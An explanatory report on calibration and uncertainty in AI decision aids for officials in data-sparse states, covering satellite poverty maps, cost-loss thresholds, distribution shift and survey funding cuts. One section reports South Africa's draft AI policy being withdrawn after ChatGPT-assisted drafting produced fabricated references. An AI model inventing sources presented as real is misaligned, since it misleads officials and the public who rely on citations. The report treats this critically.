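# How AI Decision Aids Should Express Uncertainty to Officials in Data-Sparse States

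## Decision aids, thin data and the meaning of confidence

An AI decision aid is a system whose output an official weighs when deciding, for example, which districts receive cash transfers, how many classrooms to build or where to send vaccine first. Some aids are predictive models, which use inputs such as satellite images or phone records to produce a number for a place or a person. Others are language models, which produce text in response to a question or an instruction. Either kind of output can come with a statement of confidence, such as a percentage, a range or a word like "probably", and an official who cannot check the answer has to rely on that statement.

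The governments that most need such help often have the least data of their own. In a data-sparse state, surveys, official records and written text cover the population poorly, so developers train the aids mostly on data from other places. A confidence figure that was right in those places may be wrong in the data-sparse state, which has few local measurements to check it against.

### Two kinds of aid

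Poverty mapping is a typical job for a predictive model. No survey agency can interview households in every African village every year, so Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model to estimate wealth from satellite images. They paired survey results for roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, gathered between about 1990 and 2020, each with a series of day and night images of the surrounding area. The model learned to predict scores on the International Wealth Index from these images. The index runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them. The researchers then applied the model to every populated place on the continent and published a map for 2021, including places no survey team had visited.

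Governments already use such predictions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo used phone records and satellite data to choose 154,238 people for monthly payments of about $20, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *African governments become customers for local AI* (2026). Togo's AI laboratory now has more than 70 projects with public agencies, in farming, health and administration.

PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) describes a language-model tool being developed for national survey teams. A team enters the standard tables from a finished household survey, and the tool drafts the final report. The developers trained the model on forty years of such reports, excluding Lesotho's, and then had it draft the Lesotho report. The 16-chapter draft was 86% accurate when compared with the real report. As of May 2026, trials with country teams were about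 to begin. An official editing such a draft needs to know where the errors are, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

*From promise to practice*, from the International Growth Centre (IGC), reports that the World Bank's ImpactAI uses a language model to summarise and compare evaluations of past policies for officials choosing between them. IGC also worked with Zambia's statistics agency to test GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on sorting people's descriptions of their work into official job and industry codes. The model did better than human coders on industries and on broad occupations, and IGC estimated that it could save about 130 workdays a year.

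### Why the data are thin

Censuses are expensive, and in some countries they are also political. Nigeria held its last census in 2006. Census figures there influence constituency boundaries and the division of public money, so every count provokes a dispute. The federal government approved about ₦800 billion for a new census, released some ₦224 billion and bought more than 760,000 digital devices, but then postponed the 2023 count indefinitely, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). Cameroon's last published census found 17.5 million people in November 2005. allAfrica's *20 ans de décalage sur le recensement qui compliquent le développement* (2026) compares that figure with the World Bank's 2025 estimate of 29.9 million, which includes a projected increase of 12.4 million since the census.

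Civil registration, the continuous recording of births and deaths, could fill some of the gap between censuses, but it too is weak. The World Health Organization assessed 40 African countries in 2026, and only 19 reported that the authorities learn of at least eight in ten deaths. Only 21 record a cause for at least eight in ten of the deaths they register. Quality control is also limited. According to allAfrica's *When Deaths Go Uncounted* (2026), only one country in four can check the quality of health data in clinics and hospitals.

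Text for training language models is also scarce in many languages. Developers train the models mainly on internet writing from North America and Europe, and IGC notes that performance drops in languages from other regions. Papua New Guinea alone has 839 indigenous languages, few of which appear much online.

Funding for statistics then fell in 2025. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports the results of a UN questionnaire sent to statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 offices that answered and found the questions relevant, 45 had lost funding since January, including all 11 from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which the offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Nearly half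 the countries did not reply, so the figures indicate that funding fell but don't provide a reliable total.

### The Demographic and Health Surveys since 2025

Where registers fail, statisticians survey households. Since 1984 they have done this in poorer countries mainly through the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). The US Agency for International Development paid for most of the programme, and the American company ICF ran it. Interviewers typically visited 5,000 to 30,000 households per country, about every five years, and asked standard questions about births, deaths, illness, schooling and water. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* points out that the surveys were the only source behind the UN's estimates of maternal mortality for 24 countries. The programme cost about $47 million a year.

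The US government ended its support in early 2025, partway through a five-year contract worth about $237 million. In *Written evidence* to a committee of the UK Parliament, Abdel Ghany (2026) says about 60 surveys were affected, including surveys already in progress in 25 countries. For several months the online archive was frozen, and researchers could not request data for new projects. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation provided an emergency grant of $39 million, which runs to June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million.

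That money has kept the archive open and restarted part of the fieldwork. PRB reports that by May 2026 ICF had released six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys were under way. The grants pay to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. They do not pay for training national staff, technical support or research on survey methods, all of which the old programme provided. According to Abdel Ghany, at the end of August 2026 the programme was still looking for donors, had no secure funding after June 2028 and lacked a governing structure. The UN task force intends to publish long-term proposals in March 2027.

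Some countries are continuing surveys with other partners. Côte d'Ivoire was conducting a 2026 survey with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and had completed 37.8% of the data collection by early July, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026). Poorer states have fewer alternatives. In the UN's 2024 population estimates, the DHS supplied 57% of the data on child deaths and 48% of the data on adult deaths for the least developed countries.

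The loss also affects the AI systems. Pettersson and colleagues took all their wealth scores from the DHS. To check in 2028 whether such a model's confidence is still justified, a ministry will need recent household interviews, which the programme may no longer supply.

### What a stated confidence means

Confidence figures are useful when they match what happens. An aid is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, because an event given an 80% chance may fail to occur even when the forecast was sound.

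In an invented example, three decision aids each give the probability of a measles outbreak in each of ten districts over the next three months. Health workers later establish where outbreaks occurred.

| District | Outbreak | Overconfident aid | Base-rate aid | Underconfident aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | No | 90% | 40% | 40% |
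| 5 | No | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | Yes | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 7 | No | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | No | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | No | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | No | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The expected calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from the frequency of events. An evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. The overconfident aid gave five districts a 90% chance of an outbreak, and three of them (60%) had one, a gap of 0.30. It gave the other five a 10% chance, and one (20%) had an outbreak, a gap of 0.10. Each group holds half the districts, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

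The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an outbreak counts as 1 and no outbreak as 0. A perfect score is 0. For the overconfident aid, the three outbreaks forecast at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the two false alarms at 90% contribute 0.81 each, the missed outbreak in district 6 contributes 0.81, and the four quiet districts at 10% contribute 0.01 each. The total is 2.50 over ten forecasts, so the Brier score is 0.25.

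The base-rate aid gives every district a 40% chance of an outbreak. Four districts in ten had one, so the aid's expected calibration error is zero. But the aid is useless for deciding where to send a vaccination team, because it treats every district alike. Its Brier score, 0.24, is still slightly better than that of the overconfident aid, which does separate riskier districts from safer ones. The overconfident aid's exaggeration hurt its score more than its information helped. If someone replaced its 90% with 60% and its 10% with 20%, the frequencies that the health workers found, its score would improve to 0.20 with no new knowledge about any district.

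The underconfident aid has the opposite fault. Every district it rated above 50% had an outbreak and none of those below did, so its accuracy is perfect. It has the worst expected calibration error of the three (0.40) but the best Brier score (0.16). A ministry that sends teams only where the aid puts the risk above 70% would send none and miss four outbreaks. Relabelling the forecasts can't fix the base-rate aid, but it can fix this one, since a few past cases would show that its "60%" means something close to certainty.

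Of the two measures, only the Brier score rewards a forecaster for giving the true probability. If the real chance of an outbreak is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The expected calibration error lacks the property, as the perfect result for a constant 40% forecast shows. It also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, and in small samples chance affects it a good deal. If a perfectly calibrated aid gives 90% to each of five independent cases, three or fewer will still come true about 8% of the time.

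Many official questions are about a quantity, such as a population or an average income. The natural way to express doubt about a quantity is to give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. To build a 90% interval, Pettersson and colleagues have their model estimate the wealth score that a neighbourhood has a 5% chance of falling below and the score it has a 95% chance of falling below, and use these as the two ends. Such intervals are tested by interval coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside. Good coverage alone is easy to achieve, for the same reason that the base-rate aid is well calibrated. For example, a range from 0 to 100 would contain every wealth score but would be of no use to officials.

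An aid can also abstain, meaning it tells the user that it is not giving an answer. The method in the poverty-mapping work labels a neighbourhood "below" if the whole interval lies below the poverty line, "above" if the whole interval lies above it, and "indeterminate" if the interval straddles the line. The answer rate is the share of cases that receive a definite label. An aid can avoid all error by abstaining every time, so a buyer should never accept an error rate without the answer rate.

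### When the place of use differs from the place of training

All these measures describe how an aid performs on the cases used to test it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. It takes three forms, which damage confidence in different ways.

*The inputs differ.* In 2021 Papua New Guinea's National Statistical Office used a model to estimate the population in place of a missing census. According to its *National Population Estimate 2021*, the model used areas with recent counts to learn how population relates to features such as night-time lights, slope and distance to a clinic, then applied that relation to areas without recent counts. One source of recent counts was a listing of urban areas, though 92 of the country's 96 districts are rural. Wherever the uncounted valleys are steeper, darker at night and more remote than the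 counted places, the model has to extrapolate, and nobody has tested its confidence there. An analyst can at least detect this kind of difference by comparing the two sets of inputs, without knowing the true population of any area.

*The outcome frequencies differ.* Deaths of children under five in the Dominican Republic fell from 32 to 22 per 1,000 live births after 2019, according to Acento's *Mortalidad infantil y embarazo adolescente cae en República Dominicana*. If a ministry had fitted a risk score to the earlier rate, the score would now overstate the average risk by about 45 percent, even if it still ranked children correctly. The change showed up in a new survey, and a country without one would go on using the old figure.

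*The relation between inputs and outcomes differs.* In Lagos, Kano and other Nigerian cities, population has grown much faster than infrastructure since the 2006 census. A model trained on 2006 data to estimate population from roads and schools would undercount these cities today. The new images might look just like the ones it was trained on, so checking the inputs would not reveal the error. Only new population counts can reveal this kind of shift, so it is the most dangerous kind for a state that rarely conducts them.

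### Three reasons for doubt

An aid that reports low confidence leaves open why, and the official's next step depends on the reason.

Sometimes the answer exists but the model doesn't have it. For example, the Papua New Guinea National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025) lists 997,545 people in Morobe province. A language model that gets this figure wrong needs the document, and the official can look the number up in a minute.

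At other times nobody has measured the quantity. No one has counted Kano's inhabitants since 2006, so no document contains the current population, and a larger model would not find it. The best available answer is a projection with a wide interval. If the decision requires a more precise figure, the government has to pay for a count.

In a third situation, a measurement exists but competent people reject it. Papua New Guinea's population figures have been in this position for over a decade. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote before the 2024 count that the last credible census was in 2000, when officials counted 5.2 million people. The 2011 census found 7.3 million, but senior staff had no training in running a census and no proper list of households, according to the Lowy Institute's *PNG needs a census, not more population estimates*. Two professors at the Australian National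 University instead projected from the 2000 count and estimated 8.8 to 9.6 million people for mid-2020, according to BenarNews' *Papua New Guinea head count begins amid census preparation concerns*.

In December 2022, an Australian newspaper obtained an unpublished UN study, based on satellite images and household surveys, that put the population at 17 million. The official figure was 9.4 million. International IDEA's *Population mystery raises governance questions* (2022) reports that Prime Minister James Marape thought the number lay between 9 and 11 million but did not know it precisely. The Lowy Institute gave two reasons to distrust the UN estimate: it implied growth of 5.5% a year since 2000, and any assumptions about household size taken from the 2011 census would carry over that census's faults. If the higher figure were correct, the country would drop from the lower-middle-income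 to the low-income category and have fewer doctors per person than the official figure implied.

The 2024 census, which counted 10,185,363 people, has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. RNZ (2024) reported that the government had cut the census budget from 300 million to 150 million kina. The count was due to start in mid-June and ran into October. The form had six questions, on name, relationship to the head of household, sex, age, marital status and citizenship. Michael Kabuni, a Papua New Guinean doctoral student and former university lecturer, argued that the census fell short of UN standards for reliable data, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025).

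The statistics office's own figures are also inconsistent. Its modelled estimate for 2021 was 11,781,559, 1.6 million more than it counted in its 2024 census. At the census's growth rate of 2.6% a year, the 2024 count implies about 9.4 million people in 2021, so the modelled estimate was about a quarter higher. The office warned that accuracy varied between the national and the local level, but it published the estimate to the last person in its booklet, without a range.

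A language model that gives Papua New Guinea's population as "11.8 million, 90% confident" repeats one official figure and leaves out the dispute over it. Lowering the percentage would not fix this, because the official needs to know the rival figures, who produced each, and how. Such disputes also undermine the measurement of calibration. Every score in the measles example depends on health workers being able to establish where the outbreaks were. Anyone testing an aid on Papua New Guinea's population must first choose which count to treat as true, and the same answer will pass or fail depending on that choice.

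## Start from the decision: what a wrong confidence figure costs

Suppose an official must decide, before the rains, whether to store food in a remote district that trucks cannot reach once the roads flood. Storing the food costs 2 million in local currency. If the harvest fails and the district has no stocks, emergency flights, lost livestock and illness cost 10 million. Storing food prevents that entire loss. A decision aid gives the official the probability of a shortage. This invented case is simple enough that we can calculate what an error in that probability costs.

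### The cost-loss rule

Storing food costs 2 million whether or not the harvest fails. Storing nothing has an average cost of 10 million multiplied by the probability of a shortage. The two costs are equal at a probability of 0.2, so the official should store food when the probability is higher and keep the money when it is lower. In general, if acting costs C and prevents a loss L, acting is better when the probability exceeds C/L, which is called the decision threshold. Meteorologists have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, cites versions from 1952 and 1977, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies the rule to AI forecasts of heavy rain over the next six hours.

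Now suppose the aid gives a probability of 0.1 for districts where shortages occur in three seasons out of ten. The official stores nothing, and the average loss is 3 million per district, which is 1 million more than storing food would have cost. If the aid instead gives 0.3 where the true frequency is 0.1, the official spends 2 million per district on storage to prevent an average loss of 1 million, which also wastes 1 million.

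The two errors cost the same only because both true frequencies are 0.1 away from the threshold. An error that leads to the wrong choice costs L × |q − C/L|, where q is the true frequency, regardless of the figure the aid gave. If shortages occur 90% of the time, an aid that gives 0.19 costs the ministry 7 million per district, while an aid that gives 0.21 costs it nothing, because the official stores the food anyway. With a threshold as low as 0.2, false reassurance can do more damage than a false alarm. Failing to prepare for a shortage that is certain wastes 8 million, four times the 2 million wasted by preparing for one that could never happen.

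An error that doesn't change the official's choice can still make a budget wrong. Suppose the aid gives a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.15. The official is still right to store nothing, but the ministry sets aside 0.5 million per district for emergencies and ends up needing 1.5 million. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of decisions that depend on the weather, uses the term "cost gap" for the difference between the cost a forecast leads its user to expect and the actual cost.

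The threshold depends on details unrelated to AI. If the ministry can sell unused food after a good harvest and recover half its money, storing costs 2 million in a bad year but only 1 million in a good one. This lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.11, so a district with a risk of 0.15 should now get food.

With enough records, an analyst can calculate what an aid's past errors cost. The formula in *MW-Nowcast* adds the cost of every action to the loss from every event that nobody prepared for, then divides by the number of cases. If the aid gave a 0.1 probability of shortage in a hundred past cases and 30 of them turned into shortages, storing nothing cost 3 million per case, while storing food every time would have cost 2 million.

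Researchers usually report the best value a forecast could achieve, as *MW-Nowcast* does by trying every possible threshold on the test data. For the aid above, this search would show that officials should act whenever the aid gives 0.1, and the aid would score as well as one with correct probabilities. That is a fair measure of what the forecast could be worth to someone who knows how to correct it. But an official without those hundred cases has to take the probability "at face value", as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it, comparing it with C/L without knowing how reliable it is. A ministry buying an aid should therefore ask what the aid is worth at face value, though officials don't always follow a stated probability so literally.

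### A correct average can hide the differences

Suppose next that the aid gives every district a risk of 0.2, which is the correct national average. If half the districts have a risk of 0.05 and the other half 0.35, the aid's figure is wrong for every district.

At 0.2 the official has no reason to prefer either choice. Storing food everywhere costs 2 million per district. Storing it nowhere costs an average of 0.5 million in the safer districts and 3.5 million in the riskier ones, which also averages 2 million. If the official knew which districts were riskier, they would store food only there, at a cost of 2 million per district, and accept the average loss of 0.5 million in the safer ones. The average cost across all districts would fall to 1.25 million. A survey that sorted the districts correctly would be worth up to 0.75 million per district, or 30 million in a country with 40 districts.

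*Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) measures a forecast's value by comparing its user with someone who knows only the average frequency and someone who knows the future. An official who knew the future would store food only where a shortage was coming, at an average cost of 0.4 million, saving 1.6 million per district. The survey achieves 47% of that saving.

A less accurate survey is worth less. If it puts each district in the right group only 80% of the time, the average risk is 0.11 in the districts it labels safe and 0.29 in those it labels risky. The official still acts differently in the two groups, but the average cost is 1.55 million, so the survey is worth at most 0.45 million per district. If its results arrive after the roads have flooded, it is worth nothing for this season's decision.

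The example also flatters the survey in one respect. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that a forecast is always most valuable, relative to perfect knowledge, to a user whose threshold equals the average frequency of the event. Here both are 0.2. Changing the cost of storing food, with everything else as before, gives these results per district, in millions:

| Cost of storing food | Decision threshold | Lowest average cost without the survey | Average cost with a perfect survey | Most the survey is worth |
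|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

If storing food is very cheap, the ministry should store it in every district, and if it is very expensive, in none. In either case the ministry would learn something true about its districts from the survey but would do the same thing, so this decision gives it no reason to pay for one.

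In the middle rows the survey is worth having, but an official who sees only "0.2" for each district would never order it. If the official reads 0.2 as each district's own risk, the districts look alike and there seems to be no reason to survey them. A more informative aid would also show that it can't tell the districts apart and that their risks probably range from 0.05 to 0.35. This information makes no difference if the official has to decide today, because the average is still 0.2, but it matters when there is time to find out more. The aid could even abstain in such districts and refer them for a survey.

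The ministry's accounts won't expose the problem either. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) proves that calibration is often enough to accurately predict a decision's average cost. The aid that gives 0.2 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, like the base-rate aid in the measles example. It leads the ministry to expect a cost of 2 million per district, and the ministry spends 2 million. The cost gap is zero, yet 0.75 million of that spending was avoidable. This is why *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* calls for both a small cost gap and a low actual cost.

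### When only the order counts

Calibration sometimes matters much less. Suppose the ministry has 6 million, enough for three districts, and will spend all of it. It only needs to know which three districts are most at risk. In the table below, the decision aid estimates each district's risk at half its true value, a serious calibration error.

| District | True risk | Aid's figure |
|---|---|---|
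| A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The food goes to A, B and C whichever column the ministry uses. The same would be true if the aid gave scores from 1 to 100 that were not meant as probabilities. For a programme with a fixed number of places, a developer can reasonably work on getting the order right before the percentages.

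The aid did no harm when it helped to divide the 6 million budget, but somebody also had to set that budget, and using the aid there can lose money. If the finance ministry asks how much the programme needs next year, the true risks put five districts above the threshold of 0.2, so the answer is 10 million. The aid's figures put only A and B above it, which makes the answer 4 million. Leaving C, D and E without food saves 6 million but causes an average loss of 9 million, for a net loss of 3 million.

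Ranking districts correctly by risk is also not enough when they differ in how much they could lose. Suppose there is money to send food to only one of two districts. The first has a true risk of 0.4 and would lose 10 million in a shortage. The second is more populous, with a true risk of 0.2 and a possible loss of 25 million. The second should get the food, because its average loss is 5 million and the first's is 4 million. An aid that gives risks of 0.5 and 0.1 ranks them correctly but puts the average losses at 5 million and 2.5 million, so the food goes to the first district instead.

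A third difficulty, more likely in a data-sparse state, is that the aid's errors may differ from place to place. The ranking in the table stays correct because the aid makes the same error everywhere. If it instead gave the correct risk in five districts and half the true risk in C, perhaps because no survey team has ever been there, C would drop from third place to fifth and its food would go to D. An official can ignore calibration in a ranking only if there is reason to think the aid's errors are similar across the places it ranks.

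### South Africa's invented references

In the examples so far, the aid has always given a probability. A language model's text usually comes without one, and readers tend to assume that a reference in an official document is real. South Africa lost its first national AI policy in 2026 because of that assumption. The case shows what can happen when an AI system's output carries no sign of doubt and nobody has the job of checking it, although South Africa is not among the most data-sparse states and no official there relied on a wrong percentage.

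The Cabinet approved the draft policy in March, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The policy proposed several new institutions, including an AI Ethics Board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Two weeks later, News24 checked the document's 67 references and reported in *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) that at least six were fictitious. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" that the reporters could not find. Others named real journals, whose editors said they had not published the articles. The department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy.

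Communications minister Solly Malatsi disagreed and withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the "most plausible explanation" was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility.

A month later Malatsi and his officials had to explain the failed checks to a parliamentary committee. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that he admitted a "massive oversight" and said internal checks had raised no concerns before the News24 report. According to ITWeb, he said that nobody had disclosed any use of AI to the ministry, that the department had no system for detecting undisclosed use, and that "we did not individually go through the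 verification of each reference". The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. The department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and some MPs worried that it was making them scapegoats for a wider lack of oversight.

Nkosinathi Ndlovu argued in TechCentral that software and a junior official could check the list in an afternoon, and that this doesn't happen because nobody is required to do it. The cost-loss rule supports checking even if we assume the references were far more reliable than they turned out to be. If each of 67 references independently has a 99% chance of being real, the chance that all of them are real is 0.99 to the power of 67, or about 51%. About half of such lists would therefore contain at least one invented reference. At that level of risk, an afternoon's check is worthwhile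 if a withdrawal would do the government more harm than losing about two afternoons' work.

The withdrawal set South Africa back far more than that. The department first planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October 2026 the date had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest, almost a year after the first draft appeared (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November, officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Meanwhile, the World Bank left South Africa off its map of countries with a national AI strategy, an omission that *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) attributes directly to the withdrawal.

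It is less clear whether the invented sources affected the policy itself. Malatsi told MPs that much of the content had faced no serious challenge before the News24 report. That is weak evidence, since the public had had the draft for only two weeks. A law lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand pointed out in Stuff that the department had not disclosed which sections relied on the false sources, or at what stage those sources entered the text. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the drafters took an idea from an invented article or added the article afterwards to support an idea they already had.

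The minister appointed a panel of seven unpaid experts to review the draft. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the panel's tasks include recommending real publications to replace the invented ones. Finding a new source for an old claim does little to test it, because someone who looks only for support will often find some. The panel can also recommend removing sections whose evidence is too weak, which is the more important safeguard.

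A confidence figure beside each reference would have prevented all this only if someone had been responsible for acting on it. The department had no rule for when to check a source, so a "60%" beside an invented article might have gone through the same approvals unread. The consultancy Deloitte had a quality-assurance process, but a report with fabricated references still passed through it. According to TechCentral, Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government in 2025. A check has to cover the particular error that matters, so officials need to identify that error first.

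### Questions to answer before choosing an aid

An official can do this before seeing any product, and should do it in writing, because it is otherwise tempting to adjust the costs later to favour the aid the ministry has already bought. The examples above depend mostly on the answers to four questions.

1. Which decision will the aid inform? "Food security" is too vague. "Whether to store food in each of 40 districts before the roads flood" names the choice, the places and the deadline. The answer should also say whether the budget is fixed and whether there is time for a survey, since these determine whether the ministry needs correct probabilities or only a correct order.

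2. Which errors could the aid cause? For the food stocks they are an unprepared shortage and an unnecessary delivery. For a policy draft they might be an invented source that reaches the Cabinet and an hour spent confirming a real one.

3. What does each error cost? A range is enough to start with. If the loss from a shortage could be anywhere between 5 and 20 million, the threshold for a delivery costing 2 million lies between 0.4 and 0.1. When the aid gives a risk of 0.25, the right choice then depends on the size of the loss, and the ministry would learn more from studying past shortages than from buying a more accurate aid.

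4. Who bears the cost? The ministry pays for the food, but families bear most of the loss when there is none. If only 3 million of the 10 million would fall on the ministry's own budget, a ministry that counts nothing else has a threshold of 0.67. It would leave even the districts with a risk of 0.35 without food, however well calibrated the aid was.

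## Where the confidence of maps, forecasts and risk scores fails

The cost-loss rule gives the right answer only if the aid's probabilities are accurate in the place where the official uses them. Developers usually test a predictive model on cases from the same surveys that supplied its training data. A model can pass that test and still fail in a country the surveys left out, as a simple wealth map shows.

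### How a model loses calibration in a new country

Suppose a model estimates the wealth of villages from satellite images, on a scale from 0 to 100. Roofs, roads and night lights indicate wealth only roughly, so the model gives a 70% weight to the score that the image suggests and a 30% weight to the average score of the training villages, which is 40. A village with a true score of 10 then gets, on average, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19, and a village with a true score of 70 gets 61. The model therefore overestimates the wealth of the poorest villages and underestimates that of the richest.

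This results from how developers train models, not from a programming error. They train them to keep the average squared error small, and pulling doubtful estimates toward the average does that. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of an image that suggests a score of 80. If the training data contain one such place and thousands that score about 70, the model's estimate will be closer to 70. When they compared predictions with survey results for African neighbourhoods kept out of training, the estimates were too high in poor places and too low in rich ones.

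The model's confidence can still be accurate in the countries it was trained on. Suppose true scores there have a standard deviation of 15, so that about two-thirds of villages score between 25 and 55. If the errors in the images are random and 70% is the best weight to give the images, a 90% prediction interval that extends about 13.5 points either side of the estimate will contain the true score in 90% of villages.

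In a country where the average village scores 20 and everything else is the same, the model still pulls every estimate toward 40. Its estimates are 6 points too high on average, and the 90% interval contains the true score only 81% of the time. About 18% of villages are poorer than the bottom of their interval and only about 1% are richer than the top, so a ministry looking for poor villages would mostly err by overlooking them.

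A model's intervals may not widen when its inputs are unfamiliar. If houses in the new country have flat mud roofs that appear in none of the training images, the model still produces an estimate, because it applies the same formula to any image, and its intervals reflect errors on familiar images. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) mapped 135 countries using surveys from 56 of them, and found larger errors far from the surveyed areas. Models trained in one country worked best in neighbouring countries and similar ones. The paper's confidence intervals depend on each location's characteristics, but that relationship could be estimated only from places that had surveys.

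The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, even between neighbouring countries. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026) modelled hunger in Nigeria and Chad and found that additional variables contributed very differently in the two countries. In Chad, food insecurity was high almost everywhere throughout the period, and patterns in place and time alone captured most of the variation. In Nigeria, conditions varied widely with conflict, economic shocks and climate. The researchers therefore fitted a separate model for each country; a single set of weights would have been wrong for at least one of them.

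### Urban and rural error

The pull toward the average also occurs within countries, because towns are usually richer than the countryside. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) showed its effects in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country, they trained a model on satellite images of a random 75% of areas, predicted average wealth in the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times.

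Much of the maps' accuracy across whole countries seems to have come from distinguishing towns from countryside, which a ministry can do without AI. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries. It was 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas alone and 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas.

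The models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth. The researchers simulated how this would affect the budget of an aid programme for the poorest 20% of areas. Depending on the country, 54% to 71% of the areas selected by a nationwide programme were among the poorest 20%. A programme restricted to rural areas did worse in some countries, where the overall range was 38% to 73%. In eight of the ten countries, the nationwide programme gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have received if it had used the survey data.

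In the Philippines and the United States the error went the other way, and rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely related there, so a model that treats dense building as a sign of wealth overlooks poor city districts. When the researchers added random errors of the same size to the true wealth figures, aid moved away from rural areas in both countries, so the opposite result came from the satellite predictions themselves. An official therefore can't assume that the bias runs in the same direction everywhere. Raising urban estimates and lowering rural ones brought the allocation closer to the truth in many countries but could make it worse in these two.

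These were favourable conditions, since every country supplied its own training data. Later work has used harder tests. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) ranked 13,985 of Sri Lanka's smallest administrative units from phone and satellite data, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with an index from the 2012 census. The study also withheld whole provinces from training to measure how much the reported performance depends on the test's design. Errors were associated with differences in wealth between a place and its surroundings. Correcting urban and rural averages would not remove these errors, because a poor settlement and its rich neighbour often have the same urban or rural label. In the African wealth map by Pettersson and colleagues, large errors in the estimates make the intervals wide.

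### Satellite models under cloud, noise and blur

Many developers now begin with a geospatial foundation model, a large network already trained on satellite images, and train only a small final layer for their own task. Sellers rarely say whether such a model's confidence is reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers presenting geospatial foundation models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

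They then tested 16 networks on four sets of labelled images. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, among them Prithvi, Clay and TerraMind. Seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers trained the final layers on clean images, then tested the networks on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

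| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 networks | Calibration error, satellite networks | Calibration error, photograph networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

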